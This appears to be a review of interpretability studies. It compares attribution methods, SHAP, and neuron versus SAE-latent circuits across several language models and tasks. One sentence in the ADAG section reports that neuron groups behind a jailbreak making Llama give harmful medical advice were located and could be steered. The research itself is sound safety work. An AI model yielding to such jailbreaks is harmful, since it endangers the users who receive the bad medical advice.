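Guo and colleagues call the first-order effect of an intervention its attribution, which is what attribution patching estimates. They compare it with the effect that a linear probe implies, where the probe is a regression of the output on a latent's score at the last token. They prove that the gap between the two has three sources:

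- The regression fits a line across prompts, whereas the gradient is the slope at each prompt. The two differ if the output is a curved function of the activation.
- The probe gives a latent credit for other things that vary with it, as in the example of the two latents. It also misses any effect the latent has at tokens that the probe does not use.
- The size of an intervention can vary together with the model's sensitivity to it. If a latent has an activation of 5 on one prompt in ten, and the gradient is 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others, setting it to zero changes the output by −0.5 on average. Multiplying the average change in activation by the average gradient gives only −0.05.

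Their experiments used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a residual-stream SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included capitals, antonyms and subtraction. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755. For latents chosen by a statistical test of importance called FDFI, the attribution was typically 3 to 5% of the probe's slope.

Direct interventions agreed with the gradients. When Guo and colleagues added a small amount of a latent's direction, the typical ratio of the actual effect to the attribution was 1.00 in all four models. When they set single latents to zero, gradients predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97% of cases and probes in 17 to 35%. The probes' figures are below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the latents had an effect where the probes predicted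 almost none, mostly because those latents were never active at the last token.

The size of the gap is also somewhat uncertain. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no test group had more than eleven prompts. A regression on so few points is noisy, although their checks for sampling noise led to the same conclusion.

The difference matters when choosing which latents to change. The candidates were ranked for 28 combinations of model and task, and each was steered by as much as its highest observed activation. Attribution put the latent with the largest effect first in 16 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe's slope in 1, so gradients are a good guide to moderate changes. But at five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the attribution by more than half for most latents, so strong steering still needs to be tested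 directly.

### SHAP scores

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. They took a layer-7 SAE with 32,768 latents from GPT-2 Small and trained two probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the latents. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. SHAP then divided each probe's output among the latents. For a linear probe, this is simply

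score = weight × (activation − average activation)

and integrated gradients gives the same result.

To test the scores, they changed 116 latents one at a time and measured how much more likely GPT-2 was to output "wonderful" than "awful". The size of a latent's SHAP score had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of its effect for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural network. The sign of the score had correlations of −0.05 and −0.16 with the direction of the effect, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's raw weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

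For the neural network, the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other much more (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is accurate. Averaging SHAP scores over sentences made them worse at predicting the direction of the effects. Among latents that were active in a sentence, the correlation with direction was 0.14 for that sentence's scores and −0.31 for scores averaged over all sentences.

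Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the scores were fairly good at identifying the latents whose activations had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. This may be because the formula gives a small score to a latent that has dropped to zero if its average activation is also close to zero.

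These results look much worse for attribution than those of Guo and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues take gradients of the language model's own output, while Xie and Al-Moubayed take them through a probe. The probe can use any latent associated with sentiment, whether or not GPT-2 uses it to choose the next word. The low correlations are therefore evidence against using a probe to find which latents affect GPT-2's output, but they don't show how well SHAP would work if applied directly to GPT-2's logits.

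## Does a circuit need more neurons than latents?

On subject-verb agreement, the answer depends on which coordinates count as neurons. Marks and colleagues found that neuron circuits had to be at least 15 times as large as latent circuits in one model and 100 times as large in another. Arora and colleagues later got near-perfect scores from about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as few units as latents need. Both groups used the same sentences and formulas, but they used different models and attribution methods and examined different parts of the MLP.

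### The agreement test

The model receives the start of a sentence and has to rank the verb form that matches the subject above the one that doesn't. The sentences follow four templates, and each one has an altered version in which the subject switches between singular and plural.

| Template | Original | Verb | Altered version | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
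| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

In the last two templates, a second noun comes between the subject and the verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "do".

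Arora and colleagues used 300 sentence pairs per template to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They scored every unit at every token position, averaged the scores over the 300 pairs, and kept the k units with the highest scores. Averaging by position makes sense because words in the same position play the same role in every sentence of a template. They measured faithfulness and completeness on the 40 test pairs for many values of k. One type of unit gives sparser circuits than another if its circuits reach faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0 at a smaller k.

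This greedy choice doesn't always find the best circuit of a given size. Suppose neurons A and B carry the same signal, and either one raises the logit difference by 1.0 but both together raise it by only 1.2. Removing one of them from the full model lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. A score based on single removals ranks both below a neuron C with an independent effect of 0.3, although a circuit with A would produce a much larger logit difference than a circuit with C. A better search might therefore find smaller circuits, whether of neurons or of latents.

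An average over the four templates is also closer to two independent tests than to four, because the templates form two pairs with similar circuits. In both models that Marks and colleagues studied, the latent circuits for the last two templates share over 85% of their latents. The circuits for the first two templates also resemble each other.

### The first comparison left out the neurons

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 nodes of a latent circuit accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the numbers were 500 and 50,000. There was a similar gap in completeness, where ablating a few latents could do as much damage as ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

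These figures cover only the later two thirds of each circuit. Early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the held-out sentences contain different words from the sentences used to choose the circuit. Marks and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness in the six-layer Pythia model from layer 2 (counting from 0) onwards.

The "neurons" in this comparison were coordinates of MLP outputs, attention blocks and the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used here. In Pythia-70M, the 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer jointly produce a vector with 512 coordinates, and the comparison used those coordinates. In Gemma-2-2B, the MLP coordinates were taken after a normalisation step that follows the MLP.

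The comparison therefore shows that latents give much smaller circuits than the arbitrary axes of the residual stream and of the vectors added to it. This is useful, but it does not show how latents compare with actual neurons.

### From MLP outputs to neurons

Arora and colleagues ran the missing comparison on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They built separate circuits from neurons, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and from SAE latents for each of the last three. The latents came from the Llama Scope SAEs that have eight times as many latents as the activation vector has coordinates. In the first round, they used integrated gradients over activations with ten steps, as Marks and colleagues had done.

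Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and only somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

It may seem odd that this change matters so much, because the MLP output is just a linear function of the neurons. The two sets of scores even have the same total. Write Δh_j for the change in neuron j between the two prompts, d_j for its output weights, Δm for the resulting change in the MLP output, and G for the averaged gradient with respect to that output. Then

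sum over neurons of Δh_j (d_j · G) = Δm · G = sum over coordinates c of Δm_c G_c

The left side sums the neuron scores in one layer at one token position, and the right side sums the scores of the MLP output's coordinates. The two sums are equal, and they differ only in how concentrated the total is among the scores.

Suppose only one neuron changes, by 2.0, and its output weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the gradient is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the dot product of the weights and the gradient is 0.5, so the neuron scores 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. Each coordinate of the MLP output changes by 1.0, so the coordinates score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The one neuron accounts for the whole effect, but a circuit of MLP outputs needs all four coordinates to do so. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 coordinates, so the credit for one important neuron can be split among many coordinates that each get a very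 small share.

The MLP output would instead give the smaller circuit if hundreds of neurons each changed slightly and all raised the same output coordinate. The equation alone doesn't favour either set of units, so the result for Llama is evidence about what the model learned.

Arora and colleagues also found that neuron scores are more spread out than the scores of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, with more extreme outliers. A greedy method needs such outliers, because a few units with very high scores can account for most of the effect. The neuron outliers are larger even though the average neuron score in a layer has to be 3.5 times smaller, since a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates.

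High-scoring neurons are also spread fairly evenly across the layers, while high-scoring MLP-output coordinates are mostly in the last two. Circuits of MLP outputs may therefore mostly show the final step, in which the model raises the logit of one verb form, and little of how it found the subject's number.

The neuron circuits do include the earlier steps. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for the prepositional phrase template. The most important neurons at the subject and the preposition after it are in the middle layers and generally respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. For example, one neuron in layer 17 has high positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. The important neurons at the last word before the verb are in very late layers and relate to the verb's form. Marks and colleagues found roughly the same route with latents in Pythia and Gemma.

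### From integrated gradients to RelP

Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which uses one backward pass with some factors frozen. This change closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents of the MLP outputs, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is a count of nodes, so a neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice.

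The benefit of RelP depended on the type of unit:

| Units | Number per token position | Effect of switching from IG to RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 458,752 | near-perfect scores at about 200 nodes |
| MLP outputs | 131,072 | more faithful circuits |
| Residual stream coordinates | 131,072 | more faithful circuits |
| Latents of MLP outputs | 1,048,576 | slight improvement |
| Latents of the residual stream | 1,048,576 | no improvement |

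The scores for neurons and MLP-output latents in the same layer depend on the same gradient, G. A latent with direction v_i has the score Δz_i (v_i · G), and the formula for neurons uses the same G. If RelP produces a better G, both sets of scores should improve.

One possible explanation is that errors in G matter more when there are many candidates. Almost every neuron has a nonzero activation that differs between the two prompts, so an error in G can make the score of any of hundreds of thousands of neurons too high. Most latents are zero on both prompts, so they score zero however inaccurate the gradient is. This would also explain why RelP helped with the coordinates of the residual stream but not with its latents. Arora and colleagues did not test this explanation. Comparing the scores with activation patching would be a good test.

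Freezing the attention weights probably doesn't hurt RelP much on this task, because the subject is in the same position in both versions of a sentence and the model has to retrieve a different grammatical number from that same position.

Residual-stream circuits are at a disadvantage however good their latents are, because all the model's information about the subject has to pass through the stream after every layer. If a circuit contained no residual-stream node after layer 10, for example, mean ablation would erase the subject's number there, whatever the circuit contained elsewhere. Such a circuit therefore needs at least one node for each of the 32 layers, and essentially the same feature may be counted 32 times. An MLP circuit can skip a layer because the stream carries information past it, so latents of the MLP outputs are a fairer comparison for neurons.

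### Single sentences and zero ablation

Researchers can't always write an altered version of a sentence, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without the altered sentences in the training data. They measured each unit's contribution relative to zero instead of to its value on the altered sentence. The test still used mean ablation and the difference between the two verbs' logits.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were considerably smaller than those made of any of the alternatives, including latents. RelP made the neuron circuits smaller still. With paired data, by contrast, neurons had matched latents only after the switch to RelP.

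A zero baseline makes it harder to choose units for the circuit. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 on every sentence and a coefficient of 0.3 always scores 0.6, although it carries no information about the subject. Adding it to the circuit changes nothing, because mean ablation would have left it at 2.0 anyway. Such scores largely cancel if singular and plural subjects are equally common and the neuron always favours the same verb form, but otherwise they fill the circuit with useless nodes. It isn't clear why this should affect latents more than neurons.

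The ranking also held when everything outside the circuit was set to zero instead of its average. Neurons were again the sparsest units, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. Zero ablation is a harsher test in one respect, because the circuit must supply everything the task needs, including what is common to all the sentences. The agreement between the two tests shows that the result does not depend on the averages.

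### Gemma 2

Arora and colleagues also ran the paired test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. In the smaller model, neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did, at similar faithfulness and completeness. The larger model showed the same pattern. They describe the neurons as competitive with the latents in both models, a slightly weaker claim than they make for Llama.

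In Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with about 65,000 latents did not give noticeably smaller circuits than SAEs with about 16,000. The smaller dictionary was apparently specific enough for this task, though a larger one could have contained a more specific latent for "plural subject" and so needed fewer latents.

Both groups studied Gemma-2-2B, which makes it especially useful for comparing their results. In the earlier comparison, 50,000 coordinates were needed to account for half the model's behaviour, while 500 nodes accounted for most of it when latents were used. If using neurons reduces the 50,000 by a factor of 100, the two counts match. The match is partly luck, because the earlier circuits also contained attention and residual-stream units, but it suggests that the two papers' results are compatible.

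### Edges instead of nodes

A list of 200 neurons doesn't show how they work together, so Arora and colleagues also tested whether RelP can find the important connections. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much of the output's score flowed along each connection between them. They then removed the weakest connections and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing connections.

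They compared RelP for direct effects, RelP for total effects (which include paths through other neurons), and integrated gradients with ten steps between the two inputs. RelP for direct effects was better than both alternatives at every circuit size. It reached over 80% faithfulness with good completeness while keeping only a fraction of the connections.

The size of that fraction is uncertain because Arora and colleagues give two figures that don't match, about 100,000 edges and 10% of the candidates. 1,000 neurons can form only 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and they put the maximum at 500,000. So 100,000 edges would be about 20% of the candidates, and 10% would be about 50,000 edges.

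Either number of connections makes the graph dense. With 1,000 neurons, each neuron has 50 or 100 incoming connections on average, far too many to trace by hand. Both numbers also look large compared with the node results, where a circuit of 200 neurons has at most 19,900 connections and is nearly perfect with all of them intact. Ranking connections by their flow seems to keep many that the behaviour doesn't need.

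The test also provides less evidence about individual connections than its name implies. Arora and colleagues run a circuit by replacing the activations of ablated neurons, so removing a connection has an effect only when it causes a neuron to drop out. If two neurons both remain in the circuit, the first still influences the second, even if the connection between them has been removed. The result is good evidence that direct flows help identify the right neurons, but showing that the retained connections are the ones that matter would require blocking individual connections while leaving the neurons in place.

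### Which change explains the reversal?

The first and latest comparisons differ in their units, attribution method, model size and MLP design. An experiment by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues helps to separate these factors. They applied RelP to Pythia-70M with the same SAEs and choice of coordinates as Marks and colleagues, using every template except the simple one. RelP made the neuron circuits more faithful than integrated gradients did, but they still needed far more nodes than the latent circuits. About 100 nodes of a latent circuit accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 "neurons" to account for half of it.

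| Model | MLP | Units compared with latents | Method | Units needed | Latent-circuit nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (Marks and colleagues) | ungated | outputs and residual stream | IG | 1,500 for half | 100 for most |
| Pythia-70M (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) | ungated | outputs and residual stream | RelP | about 1,500 for half | about 100 for most |
| Gemma-2-2B (Marks and colleagues) | gated | outputs and residual stream | IG | 50,000 for half | 500 for most |
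| Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) | gated | neurons | IG | somewhat more than latents | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) | gated | neurons | RelP | about 200 for nearly all | about as many |

The choice of units is the best explanation. When Arora and colleagues changed only the units in Llama and Gemma, from MLP outputs to neurons, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. RelP accounts for the smaller remaining difference. A better attribution method can't be the main cause, because it left most of the gap in Pythia-70M. Using a larger model with gated MLPs isn't enough either, because Gemma-2-2B is such a model and its gap was even wider than Pythia's.

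The table has no row for the neurons of an ungated model. Marks et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. used Pythia-70M but didn't test its neurons, and Arora et al. tested neurons only in gated models. So gating could still be necessary for the result, even though it isn't sufficient. Arora et al. suggest that gated MLPs may have allowed models to represent more features while keeping activations sparse. If that is right, Pythia-70M's 2,048 neurons per layer might compare much less well with latents than Llama's neurons do. Testing this would take little compute, because the model is tiny and its SAEs are public.

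The papers also differ in the types of unit their circuits contain. The circuits of Marks and colleagues combine MLP, attention and residual-stream units, so they have to account for the whole route from the subject to the verb. Each circuit in the newer comparison contains only one type of unit. When Arora and colleagues test a circuit of MLP neurons, they replace the activations of the other MLP neurons, but the attention heads keep working and can still carry information from the subject to the end of the sentence. The faithfulness formula corrects for this by subtracting the score that remains when every MLP neuron is ablated. The 200 neurons therefore reproduce nearly all of the MLPs' contribution to the behaviour, which is less than the whole computation. The same holds for the MLP-output latents, so the comparison between the two is fair, but the figure of 200 is not directly comparable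 with the 1,500 for Pythia.

### What does equal circuit size mean?

An error node counts as one unit, although in Llama 3.1 8B it is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Arora and colleagues included an error node in a circuit whenever it scored above the threshold, as Marks and colleagues had done. With one SAE per layer, a six-token sentence has 192 error nodes (32 layers × 6 tokens), so a circuit of 200 nodes could include all of them.

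Marks and colleagues state that error nodes can't be compared fairly with neurons. Counting an error node as 4,096 units would be unfair to the latents, since its useful part might lie along just a few directions, but it should count as more than one. The usual count of one therefore makes latent circuits look smaller than they are, so it can't explain why neurons caught up with latents. Without error nodes, the latent circuits would be less faithful or larger, and neurons would compare even better.

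Comparing circuit sizes is also difficult because the two types of unit come from pools of different sizes. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 at each token position. The SAEs for its MLP outputs have 32 × 32,768 = 1,048,576 latents. A circuit of 200 units at a single position would be 0.044% of the neurons but 0.019% of the latents, so the latent circuit looks more than twice as sparse when measured as a share of its pool.

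This share is a poor measure of sparsity, because adding a million latents that are never active would halve it. The amount of information needed to specify the circuit is a better measure. Picking out one of 458,752 neurons takes about 18.8 bits, and one of 1,048,576 latents takes 20 bits. By this measure, 200 latents are equivalent to about 213 neurons, so the difference in pool size hardly matters. The Gemma result also suggests this, since a dictionary four times as wide gave circuits of about the same size.

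Neurons and latents differ far more in how many are active than in how many there are in total. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues chose the SAEs in which the average number of active latents per token was closest to 100. Over 26 layers, that makes about 2,600 active MLP latents per token, while nearly all of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons have nonzero activations. A circuit of a few hundred units is therefore a fairly large share of the latents active at one position, but a tiny share of the active neurons. The SAE sets most latents to zero before anyone computes a score, yet neuron circuits reach a similar size without this filtering.

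These tests may also put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Testing a circuit of 200 nodes replaces almost everything else with averages, which greatly changes the inputs to later layers. The Llama Scope SAEs use TopK, so a latent in the circuit could fall below the cutoff during the test and drop to zero, as latents did in Li's experiments on Pythia. Measuring how often this happens in Llama would show whether this disruption partly explains why latents need as many nodes as neurons, or whether latents just represent the behaviour no more compactly.

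## Does the comparison hold on other tasks?

Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement can be as small as latent circuits, but agreement is a narrow task, a choice between two verb forms. The evidence from other tasks is less direct. Marks and colleagues compared neurons and latents in the same model for an occupation classifier. Latents did much better, although the "neurons" in that test were again coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. On state capitals, addition and antonyms, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B play roles similar to those of latents in other models. This shows that neurons can reveal the same kinds of steps, but not that a circuit of neurons can be as small as one of latents on these tasks.

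### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of occupation. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the occupation right in only 61.9% of cases. Its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from a classifier that ignored gender.

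To compare neurons with latents, they used the balanced set's gender labels to find the 55 units of each type that contributed most to the gender signal, then ablated those units. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| What they changed | Occupation accuracy | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Ablated 55 "neurons" | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
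| Ablated 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Ablated 55 latents that a person judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Measured from the 50% level, ablating latents removed 89% of the classifier's dependence on gender, and ablating "neurons" removed 38%.

The fourth row is SHIFT, the method that Marks and colleagues propose. They built a circuit of 67 latents from the biased training data, looked at the texts that activated each latent, and marked 55 as irrelevant to occupation. This required no balanced labels, yet it worked at least as well as using those labels to choose latents. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised its occupation accuracy to 93.1%. They gave up on applying SHIFT to "neurons" because they could interpret almost none of them and so couldn't tell which to ablate.

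The comparison is fair in that both types of unit come from the same model and the same classifier. But, as in the first agreement test, one neuron's output can spread over hundreds of coordinates, so ablating 55 of them may remove only part of it. Marks and colleagues also set latents to zero but "neurons" to their averages, although this probably matters little, since a latent that is rarely active has an average close to zero. The result is strong evidence that latents work better than arbitrary axes, but it doesn't show how well Pythia's actual neurons would do.

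### State capitals in Llama

Arora and colleagues used neurons to study how a model answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could answer this in two steps, by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model from their agreement test.

There was no altered question to compare with, so they used RelP with a baseline of zero to score each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of that sum. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons met this threshold.

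A language model had already written a short description of every neuron in Llama, based on the texts that activate it most. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. To test a group, they multiplied the activations of all its neurons by the same number, between −4 and 4. Zero switches the neurons off, and a negative number flips the sign of their activations.

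| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention | Effect of steering on the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. | changed |
| State | 6 | "state" in several languages; statehood | no change |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | changed |
| Texas | 2 | – | changed to capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | "capital" | changed |
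| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" | changed |

Arora and colleagues report that the changes fit the role they had guessed for each group. The most informative result came from suppressing the two Texas neurons, after which the model still named a state capital but for the wrong state. One would expect this if the model looks up the state first, but also if the two neurons simply raise the logit of "Austin", since suppressing them could then leave another capital with the highest logit. A stricter test would activate the neurons for another state and check whether the model names that state's capital.

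Arora and colleagues then steered the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions with multipliers from 0 to 2. In most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". They take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in a separate internal step.

The neuron affects the output, but it doesn't necessarily do the mapping itself. Suppose "Austin" has a logit of 12 and "Texas" has 11, and the neuron adds 2 to the logit of every capital city. Switching it off lowers "Austin" to 10, so "Texas" now has the higher logit, even if other neurons alone identified the right capital.

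### How close is the match with Claude?

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already studied the Dallas question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. Their graph has the same two steps, from city to state and from state to capital, and its categories match Arora and colleagues' six groups. Arora and colleagues find this match striking because the two studies used different models and different types of unit.

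The match is less independent than it looks, because Arora and colleagues knew the six categories before they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. Someone who searches 257 descriptions for six known themes is likely to find a few neurons for each. Some labels are also more specific than the neuron descriptions they are based on. For instance, neither neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description specific to Dallas. The steering results are better evidence than the labels, because the model's answers do not depend on the groups' names. This evidence would be stronger with a control that steers random sets of equally high-scoring neurons.

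Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand from every circuit. These neurons are active on every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry no information about the task. This step is necessary because the zero baseline can give neurons that are always active a high score on every question.

More importantly, they did not test latents on Llama for these questions or measure the faithfulness of the 257-neuron circuit. We therefore can't tell how many latents the same model would need, or how much of its behaviour the 257 neurons account for. The case does show that neurons can reveal a two-step computation that researchers had previously found with latents.

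### Grouping the neurons automatically

Choosing neurons by hand is the easiest weakness to fix. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an automatic procedure and tried it on the same questions. For each neuron and prompt, they computed how much of the neuron's activation came from each input token and how much the neuron added to each of the top logits. They then grouped neurons that were similar in both respects.

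They measure input similarity and output similarity with the cosine, replace negative values with zero, and combine the two with the harmonic mean. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.8 and an output similarity of 0.4, the result is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.53. If their output similarity is negative, the result is 0 however similar their inputs are. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, because their effects would cancel if someone steered them as a group.

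The rule works as intended. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every logit, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the groups are not sharply separate. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups, so some manual judgement remains.

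A language model then describes each group. The pipeline recovered an interpretable circuit for the capitals task. It also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice. Steering could control these groups too. This extends neuron circuits to a behaviour that matters for safety, but the experiments again trace only neurons.

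### Addition

Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the last digit of a sum. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that do the same in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, giving the model all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99.

For each possible last digit, they checked whether a neuron's RelP score was higher for sums ending in that digit than for other sums. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sum ending in that digit has a higher score than a randomly chosen sum that doesn't. A value near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the score is then reliably lower. For every digit, they found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9. One neuron in layer 21 had an AUROC of 0.999 for sums ending in 1. It accounted for 2.4% of the total logit value on those sums and 0.04% on the rest.

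Picking the best of many neurons can produce a high AUROC by chance, so as a control the researchers repeated the search for remainders after division by 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The search did find one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, which makes sense because the last digit determines both. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum instead. These results are patterns in estimated effects and don't come from interventions, but the control makes it very unlikely that the last-digit neurons arose by chance.

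In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did intervene, using ordinary addition in Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as which month comes six months after August. To locate the layer where the model combines the two numbers, they first trained a method to find a small subspace of the residual stream in which swapping values between two prompts changes the answer as if one of the numbers had changed. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, this worked with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18 and much less well just after it. The sum appeared after that MLP, so the model adds at this layer.

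They then selected neurons by their output weights instead of by attribution. If d is a neuron's vector of output weights and R projects a vector onto the subspace that holds the sum, the neuron's score is

ω = |R d| / |d|

A score of 1 means that everything the neuron writes to the stream lies in that subspace. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set either these 28 neurons or the rest of the layer's neurons to zero.

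| Task | Whole model | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The same neurons matter in all four tasks because the model treats months, weekdays and hours as numbers. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and turns 14 into February in later layers. Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the neurons with a period of 10 jointly indicate a sum ending in 2, and those with longer periods help separate 22 from 12 and 32. When only the 28 neurons were left, most errors involved two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

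The 28 neurons are not a complete circuit for addition. Feucht and colleagues ablated neurons in one layer and left the other 31 MLP layers and all the attention heads intact. Some neurons in later layers probably help to turn the sum into an output token. Arora and colleagues' best last-digit neurons, for example, are in layers 21 to 28. The count of 28 therefore can't be compared with the 200 neurons for agreement, which come from across the model's layers. There is also no latent count to compare it with, because the ablation test used only neurons.

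Feucht and colleagues also found that the 28 neurons still matter when the questions are reworded. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the circuits that three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters use for sums written as symbols, code and word problems. The part of the circuit shared by all three formats was necessary and sufficient for the arithmetic.

### Antonyms in nine languages

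Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages (54 prompts). They found neurons for the language of the prompt, the meaning of the word and the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. Lindsey and colleagues had previously found latents for all three in a Claude model, so this is again a resemblance between different models.

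Hundreds of neurons tracked the language, which is not surprising because the prompts in each language consist of different tokens. Many of these neurons scored higher on all six prompts in one language than on any of the other 48 prompts. A score unrelated to language would do this for a given language about once in 26 million tries, so these clearest cases are not a chance result.

The neurons for meaning have to work across languages. One neuron in layer 16 contributed whenever the word meant "hot" in any of the nine languages, and not otherwise. There were only tens of neurons for meanings and scales. The meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the scale neurons were only in the middle layers.

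No single neuron represented "opposite" on all the prompts, the way neuron 8079 represented capitals, and no single neuron controlled the output language. Many neurons may together represent the instruction to find an opposite. A direct comparison in Llama could show whether latents represent it more compactly.

### Inferring the user's gender

Arora and colleagues' last case is a behaviour that earlier circuit work had not covered, so there is no latent result to compare with in any model. A user mentions a personal detail, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for a Wikipedia-style summary box about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer so that the next word had to state the user's gender, then traced that word back to neurons.

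Arora and colleagues found neurons with relevant descriptions for all three answers: male, female and non-binary. One neuron in layer 18 responds to references to gender identity and pronouns. It accounted for 10.0% of the total logit value on average when the answer was non-binary and 1.8% otherwise. But a neuron can score highly just by helping to produce the word. Showing that the model had formed a belief about the user would require finding the same information before the question about gender came up. They note that the inference has no fixed token position, which makes it hard to locate.

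This case also casts doubt on excluding 12 neurons from every circuit. Seven of them appear in the results table, with average scores of 2.9 to 9.7% of the total for non-binary answers and 3.7 to 13.5% for the others. Six of the seven have an AUROC below 0.05, so their scores separate non-binary answers from the rest almost perfectly. The scores may only reflect a difference in wording between the prompts, but a neuron that is always active can evidently still contribute by an amount that depends on the task.

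### Factual recall and sentiment

Factual recall will probably be harder than agreement for neuron circuits. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang had to measure the exact effects of far more neurons for factual completion than for agreement. The effects therefore seem to be spread over many more neurons in factual completion, and a circuit of the top few hundred might leave out most of the behaviour. Dai and colleagues' results in BERT are consistent with this, since the correct answer kept most of its probability without the knowledge neurons they found.

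One result looks much more favourable for latents. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched Gemma-2-2B for the smallest set of units that could keep the model's next token the same when the prompt changed. The paper calls these units neurons, but they come from the trained replacement model in Circuit Tracer, a tool for making attribution graphs, so they are most likely transcoder latents.

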